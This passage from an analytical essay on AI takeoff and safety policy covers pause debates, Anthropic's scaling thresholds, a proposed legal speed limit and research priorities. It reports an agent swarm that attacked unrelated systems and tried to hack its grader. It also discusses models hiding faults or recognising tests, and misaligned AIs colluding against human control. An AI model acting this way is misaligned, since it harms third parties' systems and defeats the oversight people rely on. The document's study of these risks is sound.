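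Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, thinks it's too early to pause. He told Patel that a software-only intelligence explosion has a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years. He and Kokotajlo nevertheless agreed that the world needs a sensible plan, and that America should stop antagonising China if it will eventually need a global treaty.

Patel subtitled the debate with a line from it, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause that comes before people understand the danger might soon collapse, and it could use up support that a later pause would need. Christiano's old argument that a year close to the danger is worth more than a year far from it also counts against pausing now. If full automation arrives around 2040, Erdil's median, a pause in 2027 would give researchers extra time with systems that may have little in common with the dangerous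 ones.

Waiting is risky because the evidence for a pause might arrive only once the explosion has begun, when Christiano thinks slowing down will be hardest. Erdil can reply that a shortage of chips and real-world data will probably keep progress slow enough for people to react, but he estimates a 10–20% chance that this is wrong within three years. Even on Erdil's view, it seems worth securing the weights and working out how to verify a treaty now, since both take a long time and neither requires anyone to stop research.

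### Building defences instead of waiting for a threshold

Narayanan and Kapoor want safety policy to make society resilient to accidents and misuse, rather than focus on a single dangerous moment. In his 2025 debate with Cotra, Narayanan called both slow takeoff and the gap between what AI can do and what people adopt "core to my thinking".

He would assume that every model can escape and copy itself, and build defences that work even if it does. Relying on containment can make the world more fragile, because if containment ever fails, people will face a very strong model without having dealt with weak ones. If weak models spread first, defenders get practice and can improve their defences as the models improve. He compared this to an immune system.

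In biology, this means screening orders for the materials needed to make a pathogen. In cybersecurity, Narayanan wanted regular contests between automated attackers and defenders, like one that the American defence research agency DARPA ran until 2016. If attackers gained an advantage as AI improved, he would consider where to slow its progress. He opposed restricting openly available models in advance because he thought governments would lose legitimacy if they imposed heavy-handed rules to prevent speculative harms.

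Cotra mainly objected that the defenders would also rely on AI. If many powerful AIs are misaligned, they might work together against human control, and then people couldn't use some of them to keep the others in check. Narayanan accepted that he was assuming a clear warning would come in time. If none came, he said, it would most likely be because people hadn't measured the right things.

That relies heavily on measurement, much of which has to happen inside AI companies. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that outsiders can get access and find something important, but Anthropic's redactions show how little of this the public may see. Narayanan strongly supported this kind of transparency. Amodei and Lifland also support it, and both want the law to require companies to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees.

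### Rules that name a pace instead of AGI

People can follow all of this advice without agreeing on a definition of AGI. Company policies have also moved towards more specific triggers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for AI that could help people make biological weapons, AI with enough access to sabotage its developer, and AI that automates research.

Anthropic counts the research threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. It also counts the threshold as met if there is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

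- Anthropic observes or expects AI to improve twice as fast as it would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without such help.
- Automated research or engineering is a plausible cause of much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or chips, so that if the trend continues, progress will probably accelerate even more.

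Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computation and algorithms that are three times as efficient:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective compute

year at double pace: 9 × 9 = 81 times

Doubling the researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily be enough, for the reasons Cotra gave when she estimated labour uplift.

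Cotra had concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed this threshold. Anthropic came to the same conclusion four days later, but from a forecast. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company said in an amended stock market filing of November 10 that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and by what it expects from future models. The day before, Anthropic had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model didn't meet it. The statements are compatible because the documentation is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is going.

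Taking expectations into account is sensible, because by the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind them is already finished. But it also means outsiders can't check the decision, because Anthropic hasn't published the forecasts.

Crossing the threshold also doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The company used to promise to stop training at certain thresholds unless it could be sure the AI would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that it dropped that promise in February 2026, partly because competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic now plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, including from its own models. It also plans ambitious security research and regular alignment tests. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as security good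 enough to keep out state-backed thieves, but says it can't commit to following them alone.

#### A legal speed limit

Amodei's November essay outlines principles for an American law. One would limit how quickly companies can use AI to improve AI. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Unlike a ban on AGI, this rule would apply to today's systems.

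Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself and delaying one large training run by six weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also stopped releasing new advanced models to the general public. Holding back a release protects outsiders from misuse, but it doesn't slow research if the company's own staff can still use the model.

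Lifland's median estimates suggest that these measures would buy little time:

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait for every improved model, from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Lifland puts the effect of the six-week training delay at only two or three days, because the rest of the research continues.

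Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day waits almost too inadequate for words. If AI is six generations away from a critical level, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would add up to at most 6 × 14 = 84 days. The real delay would be shorter, as in Lifland's estimates, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

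Lifland still likes the idea but wants a longer wait, along with limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research. The speed limit's value also depends on how takeoff happens. It interrupts the loop in which each AI helps build the next, so it matters most if that loop drives fast progress. If chips and data matter more to progress, as Erdil thinks, the law would burden companies less but also achieve less.

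Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that any federal law should set a minimum, with states free to go further and companies still liable for harm they carelessly cause. So far, the Trump administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves on safety, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

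### Shlegeris's predictions, four years on

In 2022, Shlegeris expected that in a slow takeoff, early failures would make the danger more obvious and industry would do much of the alignment work. It isn't clear that this is a slow takeoff, but weaker AI has had time to fail in public.

#### Have failures made the danger more obvious?

The best-known failure of 2026 involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked systems unrelated to its task, sacrificed some of its members for the group and tried to hack the program grading it. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was small. Similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Amodei thinks every leading AI company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

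None of this required AGI in any strict sense, so some risk work concerns AI that companies already use, including how to contain it during tests and how to detect actions nobody asked for.

Amodei gave the Hugging Face incident as one of his two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet. He also reports that the White House has advocated steps similar to his outside evaluators, and has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. This is roughly what Shlegeris predicted, though the failures weren't the only cause, since Amodei's other reason was that AI had started to speed up its own development.

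Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that Anthropic's October filing for investors mentioned extinction only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. A company selling shares has obvious reasons to write that way, but investors got a much calmer account of the risks than readers of Amodei's essays.

Visible failures, such as an agent breaking into the wrong website, may also be less worrying than hidden ones, because they get caught. One of Shlegeris's commenters had warned that training can teach a model to hide its faults. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists similar problems among the limits of its own assessment. The models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

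#### Has industry taken over the alignment work?

Anthropic does much of this. Much of its August risk report is about whether its models could have harmful aims that nobody has noticed. The evidence includes experiments with training deliberately designed to go wrong and results from monitoring how the models are used inside the company. In one section, Claude reviews the assessment. Shlegeris had guessed that developers would start asking models to help with such checks, whether or not anyone in the safety field proposed it.

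Anthropic has also automated some safety testing. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, met in October, for automated testing to find ways around the company's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who had been competing for rewards for doing so. This work targets misuse and is easier to sell to customers than work on hidden aims.

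Anthropic's documents show that a safety researcher can no longer assume that solving a problem with current models is up to them alone. But the documents cover only one company, which presumably does more alignment research than most, so they can't show what share of all alignment research happens in industry.

It is more doubtful that industry is solving the right problems. Christiano thinks that better grading, and fixing the ways models cheat to score well, will help for the next few generations. But he doesn't think any current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI will find such a method itself during the intelligence explosion. Shlegeris had advised people worried about extinction to look for what industry would neglect. A method that still works on superintelligence is an obvious candidate, since no customer is asking for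 one yet.

### Choosing what to work on

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, distinguishes three goals: making AI safer, measuring how dangerous it is, and being able to hold it back when necessary. Companies have commercial reasons to do a lot of safety work and some measurement. They have strong reasons to avoid work on restraint, so outsiders are most likely to find neglected work there.

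Someone who expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 should choose work that can produce results within months. That could mean securing model weights, monitoring AI that does research, or working out the details of a pause or treaty. Waiting for the economy to change first would be a mistake, because on this view there won't be time.

People who agree with Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to work on screening DNA orders, defending computer networks and measuring real harm. Much of this work is worth doing even if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about takeoff, since pandemics would be a threat even without AI. This work would do less to stop a superintelligence that had already turned against people.

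Anyone who agrees with Byrnes that the dangerous kind of AI will be different from language models should study that kind while it still looks harmless. Better ways of supervising language models may not carry over to it, but better security and a tested way to pause research probably would.

Erdil's view leaves room for longer projects. Suppose a three-year project would do twice as much good as a six-month one, but only if it finishes before an intelligence explosion. Ignoring the chance of an explosion in the first six months, and counting the short project as 1,

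value of the long project = 2 × chance of no explosion within three years

If the chance of an explosion is 20%, Erdil's upper figure, the long project is worth 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, which makes it much the better choice. If the chance is 60%, which is in the range Kokotajlo considers likely, the long project is worth only 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the short project is better. Patel reports that the two men agreed their probabilities weren't hugely different, but in this example those probabilities lead to opposite choices.

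Kokotajlo's figure assumes that nobody substantially slows the AI companies down. If people working on a pause succeeded, the three-year project could become the better choice for Kokotajlo too.
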